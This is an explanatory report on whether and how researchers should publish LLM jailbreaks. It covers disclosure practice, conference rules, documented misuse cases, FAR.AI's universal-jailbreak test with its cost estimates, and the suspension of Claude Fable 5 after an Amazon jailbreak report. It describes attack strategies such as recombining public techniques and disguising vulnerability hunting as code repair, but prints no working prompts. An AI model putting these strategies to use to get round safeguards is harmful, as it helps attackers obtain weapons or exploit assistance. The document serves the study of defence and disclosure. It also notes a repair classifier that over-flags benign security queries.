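*REPRO* (2026), a paper on another attack generator, states that the researchers told no company before submitting it. They withhold the full set of attacks but will share the relevant ones on request with any company whose model they tested, so developers have to notice the paper and ask. The researchers say they intend to give advance notice when they find a previously unreported kind of attack.

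*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026), by contrast, provided a database of prompt templates for other researchers. The team also sent technical reports to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in January 2026, and the companies were still handling them when the team submitted the paper. Publishing the templates before a fix is ready would make that notice much less useful.

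Telling a developer about an attack can also take persistence. When researchers reported the attacks in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), they got no meaningful reply from Anthropic's reporting address and eventually emailed individual staff whose addresses they had found on research papers.

Nobody seems to have counted how often jailbreak papers report notifying developers. The closest figure comes from Lent and colleagues, who found no explicit mention of coordinated disclosure in 80 papers on the security of language technology. Computer security papers report notification much more often. Koch, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*, found that 16 of 23 papers that looked for security flaws reported telling the people responsible, but only 4 of 19 papers on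 privacy violations did. The samples are small, and Koch and colleagues counted any notification, not just coordinated disclosure, but the gap between 16 of 23 and none of 80 is too large for the definitions to explain all of it.

Koch and colleagues also read the calls for papers of ten conferences from 2018 to 2026, and most set no specific disclosure requirement. Security researchers evidently notify vendors because colleagues and reviewers expect it, with or without a written rule. Lent and colleagues want researchers in natural language processing (NLP) to adopt the same habits, which they call "white hat NLP" after the hackers who look for flaws in order to get them fixed. Following Lent and colleagues' advice to give developers 60 to 90 days' notice would have changed what Owiredu-Ashley and the REPRO team did, with little downside for them beyond the delay.

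### How a cryptographic commitment works

Someone who withholds an archive could quietly alter it later, perhaps by removing failed attempts before an audit. To guard against this, Schwarz offers reviewers and affected developers a cryptographic commitment to his restricted archive.

The usual way to make one relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common standard, produces a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the code, or to construct two files with the same code.

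The researcher puts the whole archive into one file, *m*, and picks a long random number, *r*. The commitment is

c = H(r ‖ m),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the archive follows directly after the random number. The researcher publishes *c* and keeps *r* and *m* private. When an auditor later receives *r* and *m*, the auditor recomputes the code and compares it with the published one. If they match, the auditor has exactly the archive that existed when the researcher made the commitment. The random number matters when the secret is short. Without it, someone who suspected the wording of a withheld prompt could hash one guess after another until the codes matched.

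Readers who never receive the archive cannot check it themselves, but if the paper includes *c*, they can rely on an auditor's report that the archive matched it. They can also be sure that two auditors who both report a match examined the same file. If the researcher releases the prompts years later, when they no longer work, anyone can confirm that they are the originals. Schwarz offers his commitment only to reviewers and affected developers, so ordinary readers get none of these benefits. Printing *c* in the paper would take one line and reveal nothing useful about the archive's contents.

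A commitment only prevents a researcher from changing the archive afterwards. It does not show that the archive is honest, because the researcher could have invented transcripts or left out the failures before committing. Pliny announced in July 2026 that he was withholding a universal jailbreak. If he had posted a commitment with the announcement, he could not have substituted a better prompt later, although nobody could have tested the prompt.

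### What conferences require

Academic conferences limit what researchers can withhold when they publish. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, introduced an open-science policy in its *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024) that required researchers to share their results or explain why they could not. The Papillon team wrote its release statement to comply with a policy of this kind. USENIX Security has strengthened its sharing rules since its 2025 meeting.

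For the 2026 meeting, USENIX let researchers withhold some material for ethical reasons, such as exploits for undisclosed software flaws. It still expected them to publish the rest, such as source code, and warned that it would reject papers that withheld material without a satisfactory reason.

This rule suits ordinary software flaws, where the exploit is usually the dangerous part and the surrounding code is fairly harmless. For an automated jailbreak, it protects the wrong thing, because the source code that researchers are expected to share is the attack generator. A team that follows the example literally will withhold the prompts because they resemble exploits, even though a developer can block them, and publish the program that generates new ones, as the Papillon team did.

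USENIX's preliminary rules for 2027, which already apply to papers under review, handle this better. They now list "adversarial risk" as a reason to withhold any kind of material. Researchers should still give reviewers the withheld material if they can, and reviewers must keep it confidential. A team could therefore show reviewers a working generator and publish only a description of it. Researchers must publish whatever can be made public as a condition of acceptance.

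USENIX has relaxed its ethics requirements. According to Koch and colleagues, the 2026 rules required researchers to analyse how their work might affect each group with a stake in it, or to justify another approach. For 2027, USENIX strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. Reviewers can still ask for more information and reject a paper on ethical grounds, though USENIX expects most papers to need little ethical analysis. Researchers must now explain what they share, but they don't have to discuss the harm that sharing it might do. This is probably reasonable for most security research. For jailbreak papers, however, the potential harm is the harder part of the decision about what to share, and it may be discussed only if a reviewer raises it.

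Other conferences have moved the opposite way. Koch and colleagues report that in 2026 ACM CCS, another major security conference, began requiring an ethics section in papers that raise ethical concerns, including those that analyse vulnerabilities in real systems. The section should weigh risks against benefits and describe steps to limit harm, such as disclosing to the affected parties. NDSS, a third such conference, has for years asked researchers who report a potentially serious vulnerability to discuss their disclosure plans.

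Under the 2027 USENIX rules, anonymous review and the publication schedule are also no excuse for not warning developers. Researchers may report vulnerabilities to companies while their anonymous papers are under review, and may ask USENIX to hold back an accepted paper until the conference opens on 11 August 2027. Final papers from the first round are due on 14 January, so a team could give a developer almost seven extra months.

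### Releasing tools and reporting flaws

Researchers who build AI systems that hack computers face a similar decision, and most publish their tools. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 16 papers describing 15 such prototypes. The papers included some discussion of ethics for 13 of the prototypes, but only one paper mentioned an ethics board. Ten papers released their code or other material in full, and three more printed example prompts. The most common justification, given in 60% of cases, was that defenders need to prepare for attackers who use the same methods.

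Happe and Cito counted any mention of ethics as a discussion, however, even a single sentence in one paper. They also found a paper whose results and ethics sections disagreed. The results section reported that the system completed attacks in five of ten simulated networks and partly succeeded in nine, while the ethics section played down the danger because the system had only a few exploits. Authors have an obvious reason to stress a system's power when describing results and its weakness when defending its release. Happe and Cito recommend that the two sections be consistent, which would be a good test for jailbreak papers too.

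They also recommend that researchers report individual vulnerabilities to the people who can fix them, and argue that general-purpose tools can be public, as they commonly are in the security industry. They think the growing independence of AI systems calls for precautions such as human supervision, but doesn't justify keeping tools secret. They built some of the prototypes they reviewed and had released the code, so they were partly judging their own practice.

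The distinction between the prompts and the method that generates them is less helpful for jailbreaks, because developers can rarely fix them one by one. When researchers report the prompts to the developer and publish the generator, the developer gets examples of the failure but not its underlying cause.

The researchers in the survey also disagreed about secrecy. One group withheld its code because it thought the dangers of release outweighed the benefits. CyBench, a paper that presents a set of hacking tests, argued that secrecy can make a result impossible for others to reproduce, even though openness doesn't guarantee that they can reproduce it.

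### If others cannot reproduce the result

The CyBench team's complaint applies most strongly to Shah and colleagues, who withheld both the prompts and the process. Their finding that Claude 2 was the most vulnerable of the three models they tested was scientifically interesting, because it supports the doubts that Zou and colleagues had about Claude 2's apparent resistance to the 2023 generator. But other researchers had to take the finding largely on trust.

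Outsiders couldn't re-score the full set of answers either. Shah and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether each answer was harmful, then checked 300 of its verdicts by hand and found that it had missed about a third of the harmful answers. The true success rates were therefore probably higher than the published ones, and outsiders with the full set of answers could have measured the difference.

Withholding only the prompts does less damage. Readers need the original prompts to repeat a result exactly, but they can check whether the method works by generating new ones, which are also a better test of a general claim. Owiredu-Ashley held one conversation for each combination of task and model, and warns that none of his percentages is a stable property of any model, so readers would learn more from running a hundred more conversations than from seeing the original prompts.

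Even full disclosure allows replication only for a limited time, because developers alter or retire hosted models. Someone who runs Papillon's scripts in 2026 may no longer have access to the model versions used in the original tests.

Researchers can reduce the problem without a full release. The REPRO team printed one complete attack and the answer it produced, to show that the harmful answers were real. This is persuasive evidence about that answer but weak evidence about the others, because the team chose which one to print. Giving reviewers confidential access, as USENIX now requests, provides better evidence because reviewers can pick their own examples, provided they have time to look.

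### If a reader can rebuild the attack

Withholding prompts does nothing to stop someone who can easily recreate them. This objection clearly applies to Papillon and REPRO, since the REPRO team even suggests that people use the released code to generate their own attacks. The team must be withholding its own set to keep finished prompts away from people who won't run the code.

When a paper publishes no code, the protection from withholding part of the method depends on how much work that part saves. Shah and colleagues estimate that a successful attack of their kind takes one to four hours by hand. Their automated version, which relied on one hand-written prompt that they withheld, produced 45 answers on one harmful topic in less than ten minutes and for less than $3. At those rates, covering all 43 topics in their study would take up to about seven hours and $129 with the prompt, compared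 with 43 to 172 hours, or about one to four working weeks, by hand.

That would discourage someone who wanted to misuse the model on a large scale. Someone with one harmful request would lose only an afternoon, although the estimates come from experienced researchers and a beginner would need longer. The delay is more likely to stop a bored teenager than a criminal with a serious purpose.

Better models will shorten these times. Shah and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 generally failed to write usable jailbreaks where GPT-4 succeeded, and expected stronger models to make stronger attacks possible. The results of *Claudini* suggest that programming agents can now do much of this work. Refusals can still be a real obstacle, as Owiredu-Ashley found with GPT-4. But he released an attacker model that doesn't refuse, which weakens the protection for every paper that relies on refusals, including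 papers by people who withheld their own prompts.

### If the researcher decides who gets access

Researchers who offer prompts on request have to decide who gets them, usually without training, staff or published criteria. The Papillon team promises a strict review but doesn't explain in its release statements who conducts it or what makes a researcher "verified". Owiredu-Ashley asks people to contact him directly. He limits summaries of the two withheld tasks to verified safety researchers but sets no such condition for the prompts, which are surely more dangerous than the summaries.

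An individual can check that an email comes from a university, but not what the sender intends. Vetting also excludes some honest people. Schwarz restricts his archive to reviewers and affected developers, so an independent researcher like him would not qualify. This narrow rule is at least easy to apply and hard to cheat, and it gets the evidence to the people who can repair the models.

Researchers also have self-interested reasons to withhold prompts. A request may come from a rival, or from a critic who hopes to show that the result is wrong, and safety is an easy reason to refuse. Withholding can also make an ordinary finding look more dangerous than it is, because outsiders can't check it. Researchers can act on either motive in good faith, because people readily believe that their own discoveries are important.

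Happe and Cito note that vendors of commercial software for controlling compromised computers often check buyers' backgrounds, but that comparable open-source programs are free to download. Vetting the buyers of one product does little when anyone can download an equivalent, and the same is true of withholding a prompt when its generator is public.

A better gatekeeper would be an organisation that has no stake in the result and can still handle requests after a doctoral student has graduated. Conferences come close, since their reviewers already handle confidential material, but reviewers get access only to judge a paper. If a conference kept the prompts after publication and applied written criteria to later requests, critics could ask someone other than the researcher they are criticising for access. The conference would need staff for this, and would have to protect a growing collection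 of working jailbreaks that attackers would have good reason to steal.

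## What attackers do, and could do, with public jailbreaks

Withholding a prompt protects people only if attackers would otherwise have used it. Some attackers copy published jailbreaks, but the evidence is limited, and much of it comes from companies describing attacks on their own products. The evidence of what attackers could do with public material is better, because researchers can test that directly.

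### Copied prompts in Google's records

The clearest report came from Google's threat intelligence group, which published a study in January 2025 of how hackers and propagandists used Gemini, the company's chatbot. The study, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), describes the jailbreak attempts as "basic and based on publicly available prompts". Fortune (2025) recounts one case in which a group tried several public jailbreak prompts to get Gemini to write attack code in Python. Such attempts were a minority, and much of the other activity was research that may not have needed a jailbreak. For example, groups backed by China looked up American military and technology organisations, and North Korean groups read about nuclear power plants in South Korea.

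According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, Google found state-backed hackers from more than 20 countries misusing Gemini, but none had discovered a novel technique or vulnerability. This suggests that the public jailbreak prompts they copied achieved little against Gemini at the time and that, as far as Google could see, these groups had nothing better of their own.

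Google's finding describes the attackers it caught well but is a weak guide to the rest, because a copied prompt is much easier to recognise than a private one. A developer can search its records for a known text, but it has nothing to match against a prompt that an attacker wrote and kept secret. Suppose 100 attackers copy public prompts and 100 write their own, and the developer catches 90 of the copiers and 10 of the writers. Copiers would make up 90% of the attackers it caught, but only 50% of all attackers. The attackers it catches probably also fail more often than those it misses, since repeated refusals draw attention to an account.

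In November 2025, Google (2025) reported that hackers had begun to use AI-enabled malware in real operations, including programs that alter their own behaviour while running. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, wrote that until the January report hackers had used Gemini mostly to work more productively. The change shows that hackers rely more on AI, but not that they use more jailbreaks, because a model may not refuse a request for ordinary-looking code. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, but they don't say where the jailbreaks came from.

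### The underground market of 2023

To learn what criminals use, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, searched 13,353 listings on nine underground marketplaces and forums, covering November 2022 to October 2023. They found 14 AI services that offered to write malware, phishing emails or scam websites, and called them "Mallas", from "malicious LLM application". They bought seven of the services and got two more as free samples.

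Three of the 14 services relied on jailbreak prompts. Five used what Lin and colleagues call uncensored models, which answer harmful requests without a jailbreak. One used a model with its safeguards in place, and they do not give a method for the other five. The count of three may be low, because they list one service as uncensored even though its network traffic contained references to both GPT-3.5 and a jailbreak. Moving that service to the jailbreak group would leave four in each.

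The services built on jailbreaks were often cheaper than those built on specially trained models, perhaps because buyers could get something similar free from a forum. They also lasted longer. By March 2024, only four of the nine services that Lin and colleagues had obtained were still accessible, including all three that used jailbreaks. Three others stopped as soon as OpenAI retired the older models they used or claimed to use, but this also took those models away from all honest customers.

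Sales figures are a poor measure of harm in this market because some buyers apparently get nothing for their money. WormGPT took in $28,325 in less than two months, but the researchers paid for it and never received access, and other buyers complained of the same thing.

Jailbreaks were far more common among free projects. Lin and colleagues also examined Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where people build chatbots on other companies' models, and identified 198 projects that could produce malicious content. Of these, 143 displayed a jailbreak prompt on their pages. Another 54 hid theirs, but the researchers reconstructed them. In total, 197 of the 198 projects used jailbreak prompts, compared with three of the 14 paid services. This makes sense because most of the models on these websites had safeguards, while a seller with a server could choose a model without any.

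The projects on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, against 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary projects. This shows strong demand for chatbots without restrictions, but probably not every use was an attempted crime. A project qualified if it produced usable malicious content in at least one of three tries, whatever its visitors asked it for. The results also overstate how well the prompts would have worked later, because the team tested the projects in September and October 2023, just before OpenAI released the version of GPT-3.5 that blocked most of the forum jailbreaks Shen and colleagues had collected.

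Lin and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, FlowGPT and Poe, and also published 182 jailbreak prompts. The argument that attackers already had the prompts is fairly strong for 127 of them, which anyone could read on the project pages. The other 55 came from hidden prompts and the code of paid services, so publication gave them to people who previously could only use the finished chatbot. FlowGPT had not replied by the time the team submitted the paper. In March 2024, 63 of the 73 projects on FlowGPT and 87 of the 125 on Poe were still available.

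### Stolen accounts and the Storm-2139 case

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to Azure OpenAI, its paid service for running OpenAI's models, to create illicit content. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft concluded that thieves had collected the keys from public websites. Microsoft sued ten foreign defendants in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024.

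An amended complaint followed in February 2025. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four alleged developers, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft calls the wider group Storm-2139 and accuses members of breaking into accounts and changing what the AI services would do. According to Security Affairs' summary of the case, it also accuses them of reselling access with guides to producing illicit material. Customers allegedly made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names.

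In the complaint, Microsoft (2025) describes the core of the scheme as "stolen customer credentials and custom-designed software". It sues under federal racketeering law and Virginia state law, and asks for damages and an order to stop the conduct. No judgment appears to have been reported, so these remain allegations.

If the allegations are true, this was a serious business in bypassing safeguards, and the stolen keys mattered at least as much as the copied jailbreak prompts. A developer that notices abuse normally closes the account, but this account belonged to an innocent customer, and the group could move to another. The guides are closer to a hobbyist's forum post, except that the readers were paying customers.

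Microsoft's complaint concerns people who allegedly used attack software on stolen accounts and sold the result. Microsoft can hardly object to all attack software, since it distributes its own toolkit, PyRIT.

The Record reports that Microsoft left the prompts and images out of its court filings to stop them from circulating further. That was sensible, since anyone can copy a prompt from a public court record, but it also means outsiders can't compare the group's prompts with those already on forums.

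### Jailbreak training in Boko Haram

Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, to study how its two factions use AI. *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (Washington Examiner, 2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026. The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the tools the factions used.

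HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that foreign operatives came to the camps, handed out laptops and taught selected commanders to prompt and jailbreak chatbots. One session reportedly gathered 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. When a chatbot refused a request, trained users tried to get around the refusal or asked the trainers for help. They switched accounts when a company blocked one. Both factions set up specialist AI units, which also managed paid subscriptions on several platforms.

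Barton-Cooper and Gleave summarise this as Boko Haram training its members to jailbreak, which is broadly accurate, though only a select few were trained. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the tools and had to pass their questions up to a commander or an AI unit.

These are the memories of people who have left the group, and outsiders can't easily check them. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved in 2024, yet HSToday dates the training sessions from 2023 to 2025, so some of the testimony may be second-hand. Juelich claims only that users got past "some safeguards", and some of their questions were general enough that a chatbot might have answered anyway. She did not test the methods on the latest models, measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Former members did credit it with more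 powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks, but AI-assisted plans could also go badly wrong. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that one faction used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that fighters could cross trenches, and 18 of them died in training.

HSToday's account does not trace any of the jailbreaks to a published prompt. The trainers may have learned them from public posts or other militants, or found them by experiment. Juelich thinks that knowledge of AI spreads between armed groups through the same channels as weapons skills and knowledge of drones.

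If so, withholding prompts protects less than it seems to. It works fairly well against isolated individuals who can only copy prompts, but one competent trainer can supply prompts to a whole organisation of people who would not have understood a research paper.

### How FAR.AI built its test

The best evidence of what public material makes possible is FAR.AI's July 2026 test, which found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of four leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains how the test worked.

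They assembled 67 techniques. Of these, 23 carry the forbidden request and can work alone, and the other 44 modify it or follow it up. The techniques can combine in more than 100 million ways, so the team tried only 1,500 combinations on each model, 1,000 drawn at random and 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together. All were fixed texts. The team left out methods that adjust an attack to a model's replies, including the 2023 generator, because running them on this scale would have cost too much.

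Most of the techniques came from research papers, code repositories and online communities. FAR.AI writes in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that a simple web search could turn up some of the building blocks in about fifteen minutes. But the team rarely copied prompts word for word. It expected copies to work less well because developers block widely circulated texts, so it wrote new versions based on the same ideas. The test therefore measures what a skilled team can do with public ideas, not what a novice can do by pasting public prompts, which is closer to what Google observed.

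The 360 harmful requests covered five areas equally: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests that would be dangerous whatever the reason for asking, and two outside experts reviewed each of these. The other half were plainer requests with obvious bad intent.

Running every combination on every request would have been very expensive, so the team tested in three rounds. A combination first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in an area, then on half of 24 new ones. The team tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in that area and counted those that succeeded on at least 54 (75%) as universal.

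An answer counted as a success only if it passed three automated judges, which assessed whether the model had complied, whether the answer was relevant, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. Compared with human reviewers' verdicts on 600 answers, this method wrongly reported success for 2.3% of failed attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones. The totals are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

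### Results for the four models

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 if one exists |

The totals understate the expert's advantage, because the expert had only half as many attempts as the random search. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, against 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Knowing which techniques work and which to leave out therefore raised the success rate roughly 12-fold on Grok and 26-fold on Gemini. This supports the view that a current ranking of jailbreaks is more dangerous than an unsorted collection. However, the expert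 and the random search did well in the same areas, so the expert did not find different weaknesses.

The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also yielded no universal jailbreak. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four areas.

Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the judges missed a third of the real successes in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses can't have been perfectly even, given the ten universal jailbreaks found for Grok 4.3, but they could well have hidden others.

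Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted fixed combinations of mostly public techniques, which is a real achievement, but a zero in this test doesn't mean that a model has no universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute had found one for GPT-5.5 within six hours, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report another for GPT-5.6 Sol that obtained help with cyberattacks.

### What the dollar figures mean

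The averages of $58 and $278 are the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker usually needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also made a more careful estimate, which is roughly

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before one works × attempts per candidate.

The last factor depends on how the attacker tests. Timm and colleagues calculate that confirming a universal jailbreak with reasonable statistical confidence takes 103 requests, but eight are enough to eliminate most failures. Suppose one candidate in 20 is universal and one in ten passes the short test. An attacker who runs the full test on every candidate needs about 2,060 requests to find a universal one. An attacker who starts with the short test needs eight requests for every candidate and another 95 for each one that passes. That averages 17.5 requests per candidate, or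 350 in all.

The full estimate also accounts for near-duplicates among the successful jailbreaks. For an attacker who uses the short test, the estimated cost for Grok ranges from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for cyberattacks, and for Gemini from $307 to $581. Both ranges exclude biology, where no jailbreak succeeded. FAR.AI's announcement gives only $24 for cyberattacks with Grok, which appears to be the simpler average.

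The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. After 1,000 random candidates all failed, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would work, and it converted that limit into a minimum cost. The figure partly reflects the size of the search, since ten times as many failures would have raised it about tenfold without any change to the models.

All these figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They include the price of the requests but not of the accounts, and a company that monitors its service might close an account long before the attacker had sent hundreds of requests about nerve agents. In the real cases, Storm-2139 allegedly used other people's accounts, and Boko Haram's units kept several accounts and switched between them.

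The team checked whether the answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Earlier research found that jailbreaking could make a model's answers worse. Timm and colleagues cite newer work suggesting that this effect disappears as models become more capable, so it would be unwise to rely on it for protection. Turning a successful answer in this test into a working weapon would still take more work.

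### What FAR.AI released

FAR.AI published its method, the results for each model and a general account of the kinds of technique used, but withheld operational details of the successful jailbreaks. It abridged the two model answers it printed, and its chart of how much individual techniques helped identifies some only by number. The expert's results suggest that FAR.AI was right to withhold these details.

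The companies received an unredacted version before publication. FAR.AI doesn't specify how much notice they had, but it tested Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July and announced the results on 29 July, so Grok's developer had little more than two weeks at most. That would have been very short notice if the report had included the prompts. It is much easier to defend for a report that omits them, although attackers could still learn from it which models to try.

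Government bodies, AI safety institutes, leading developers and "established security researchers" can request the full version by giving their name, organisation and intended use. This arrangement is clearer than what most academics offer, but it probably excludes the hobbyists who came up with some of the techniques.

### Tracing harm to a publication

None of this establishes how much harm any particular publication has caused. Timm and colleagues list state-backed hackers and lone attackers who used AI to plan shootings and bombings, but not all misuse of a model involves a jailbreak, let alone one from a public source. Even when an attacker's prompt matches a published one word for word, the attacker may have received it privately from someone who was using it before it was published. An attacker may also have learned an idea from a paper and reworded the prompt so much that it no longer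 matches any published one.

The larger difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the publication. For ordinary software, Bilge and Dumitraş partly addressed this by comparing attacks on the same flaws before and after their announcement. The developer of a hosted model could similarly search its records for use of a template before and after it was published. Suppose 20 accounts a month used the template before publication and 500 afterwards. The rise of 480 would show that publication spread the template. But if use of other jailbreaks fell by 300 accounts over the same period, perhaps only 180 accounts were new to jailbreaking and the rest had switched.

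Even this comparison could mislead. Hobbyists often publish jailbreaks soon after a model's launch, when curious people are experimenting with it, so use might have risen anyway. The developer would also have to judge how many of the answers were useful. The developer of an open-weight model cannot make the comparison, because it does not normally see how people use their copies.

Without such comparisons, the shortage of documented harm is weak evidence that publishing jailbreaks is safe. The documented cases are equally weak evidence for keeping jailbreaks secret, since much of the misuse involved stolen accounts, uncensored models or personal training. Developers of hosted models could produce better evidence from their own records, but they have a reason to keep the results private, since proof that a published prompt did serious damage would also show that their safeguards had failed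 to stop it.

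## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak report

A jailbreak can have large consequences even when no attacker is known to have used it. In June 2026 the US government learned of an unpublished report by Amazon researchers who had got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. The government's response led Anthropic to withdraw the model from every customer for almost three weeks.

### From release to suspension

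On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and, according to Anthropic, finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. It released Fable 5 to the general public with much stronger safeguards. Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private testers had attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

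Within 48 hours of the launch, Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have bypassed the safeguards. A month later, Pliny chose to withhold a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied that a jailbreak claimed publicly shortly after the launch was real.

The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order, an export control, barred foreign nationals anywhere from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its statement that day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had by then read a report that it inferred was the basis of the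 order.

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest description of the finding. The Amazon researchers presented the search for flaws as ordinary code repair, and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

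Anthropic's main defence is that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The company reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, much older model. If this is right, the answers in the report added almost no risk.

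This does not show that the technique's marginal risk was close to zero. The researchers tried it on particular software, and Anthropic's first statement described the flaws they found as minor and previously known. Known flaws may have appeared in other models' training data, which would make them easy for those models to find. A better test would check whether the technique gets Fable 5 to find flaws that otherwise only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic states that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" but does not describe such a test.

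The exploit code is also harder to dismiss than the rest. Anthropic's statement of 12 June didn't mention it, and the later post describes it as part of routine defensive work. But Anthropic's published list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block includes exploit development among the high-risk uses. The safeguards therefore let through something they were meant to block, even if a far weaker model would have written the same code.

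Most of the evidence about severity, including the results for the weaker models, comes from Anthropic, and few outsiders have been able to check it. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the jailbreak was minor at most and calls the American response outsized, but acknowledges having few specifics. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* mentions a podcast in which the security specialist Katie Moussouris discussed reviewing parts of the Amazon report, so at least one person outside the companies and the government appears to have seen some of it.

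The most important assessment is from the government's own testers, but it too is reported by Anthropic. The company writes that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought this of the original safeguards, its opinion is hard to reconcile with an order that withdrew the model from the public because of them. Perhaps the officials who issued the order had not asked CAISI, or thought that even strong safeguards were not enough for this model.

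In July, FAR.AI tested Fable 5 independently of Anthropic and found no universal jailbreak. This result supports the claim that the safeguards are strong in general. It does not confirm or refute the Amazon finding, because FAR.AI used its own techniques, looked only for universal jailbreaks, and ran the test after the repair.

### The repair and its cost

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic says only that CAISI praised the safeguards in general, so the figure should be attributed to Anthropic.

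A 99% block rate is less protective than it sounds if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, however, and Anthropic would have many chances to close an account that sent 100 suspicious requests. The company also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. The larger uncertainty is how well the classifier blocks a reworded version of the technique, since the published figure covers only the version in the report.

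The new classifier, added as a repair, also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. The Resilient Cyber article reports that when its author asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks while writing the piece, the safeguards handed him over to Opus 4.8. One anecdote doesn't establish a rate, but it shows how the safeguards can affect security staff and researchers, who ask about attacks all day and most of whom have no harmful purpose.

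### Effects of a report that nobody published

Arguments about releasing jailbreaks usually weigh the benefit to attackers against the benefit to defenders. In this case the most important reader was a government, which, unlike either group, could order the model's removal. Keeping the report private may have denied attackers the details, but it also left customers unable to judge whether the order was justified.

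Techzine reports that OpenAI held back the general release of its GPT-5.6 models and chose a staggered release instead. It guesses that the Fable 5 case had frightened the company.

Anthropic does not say how the report reached the government, or whether Amazon had warned Anthropic first. The two companies were certainly in contact, since Amazon is a Glasswing partner and sells access to Claude through its cloud service. Anthropic had its new classifier ready within 18 days of the order, so coordinated disclosure with a 30-day embargo would probably have given it enough time to fix the problem without interrupting service.

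The government had a reason not to wait. An official who hears that a jailbreak can turn a public model into an expert hacker can't tell right away whether the model's answers were ordinary. If they weren't, 30 days is a long time to leave the model open to foreign attackers. The order's speed is therefore easier to defend than its vagueness. The government had little to lose by telling Anthropic exactly which finding prompted the order, and doing so might have shortened the suspension.

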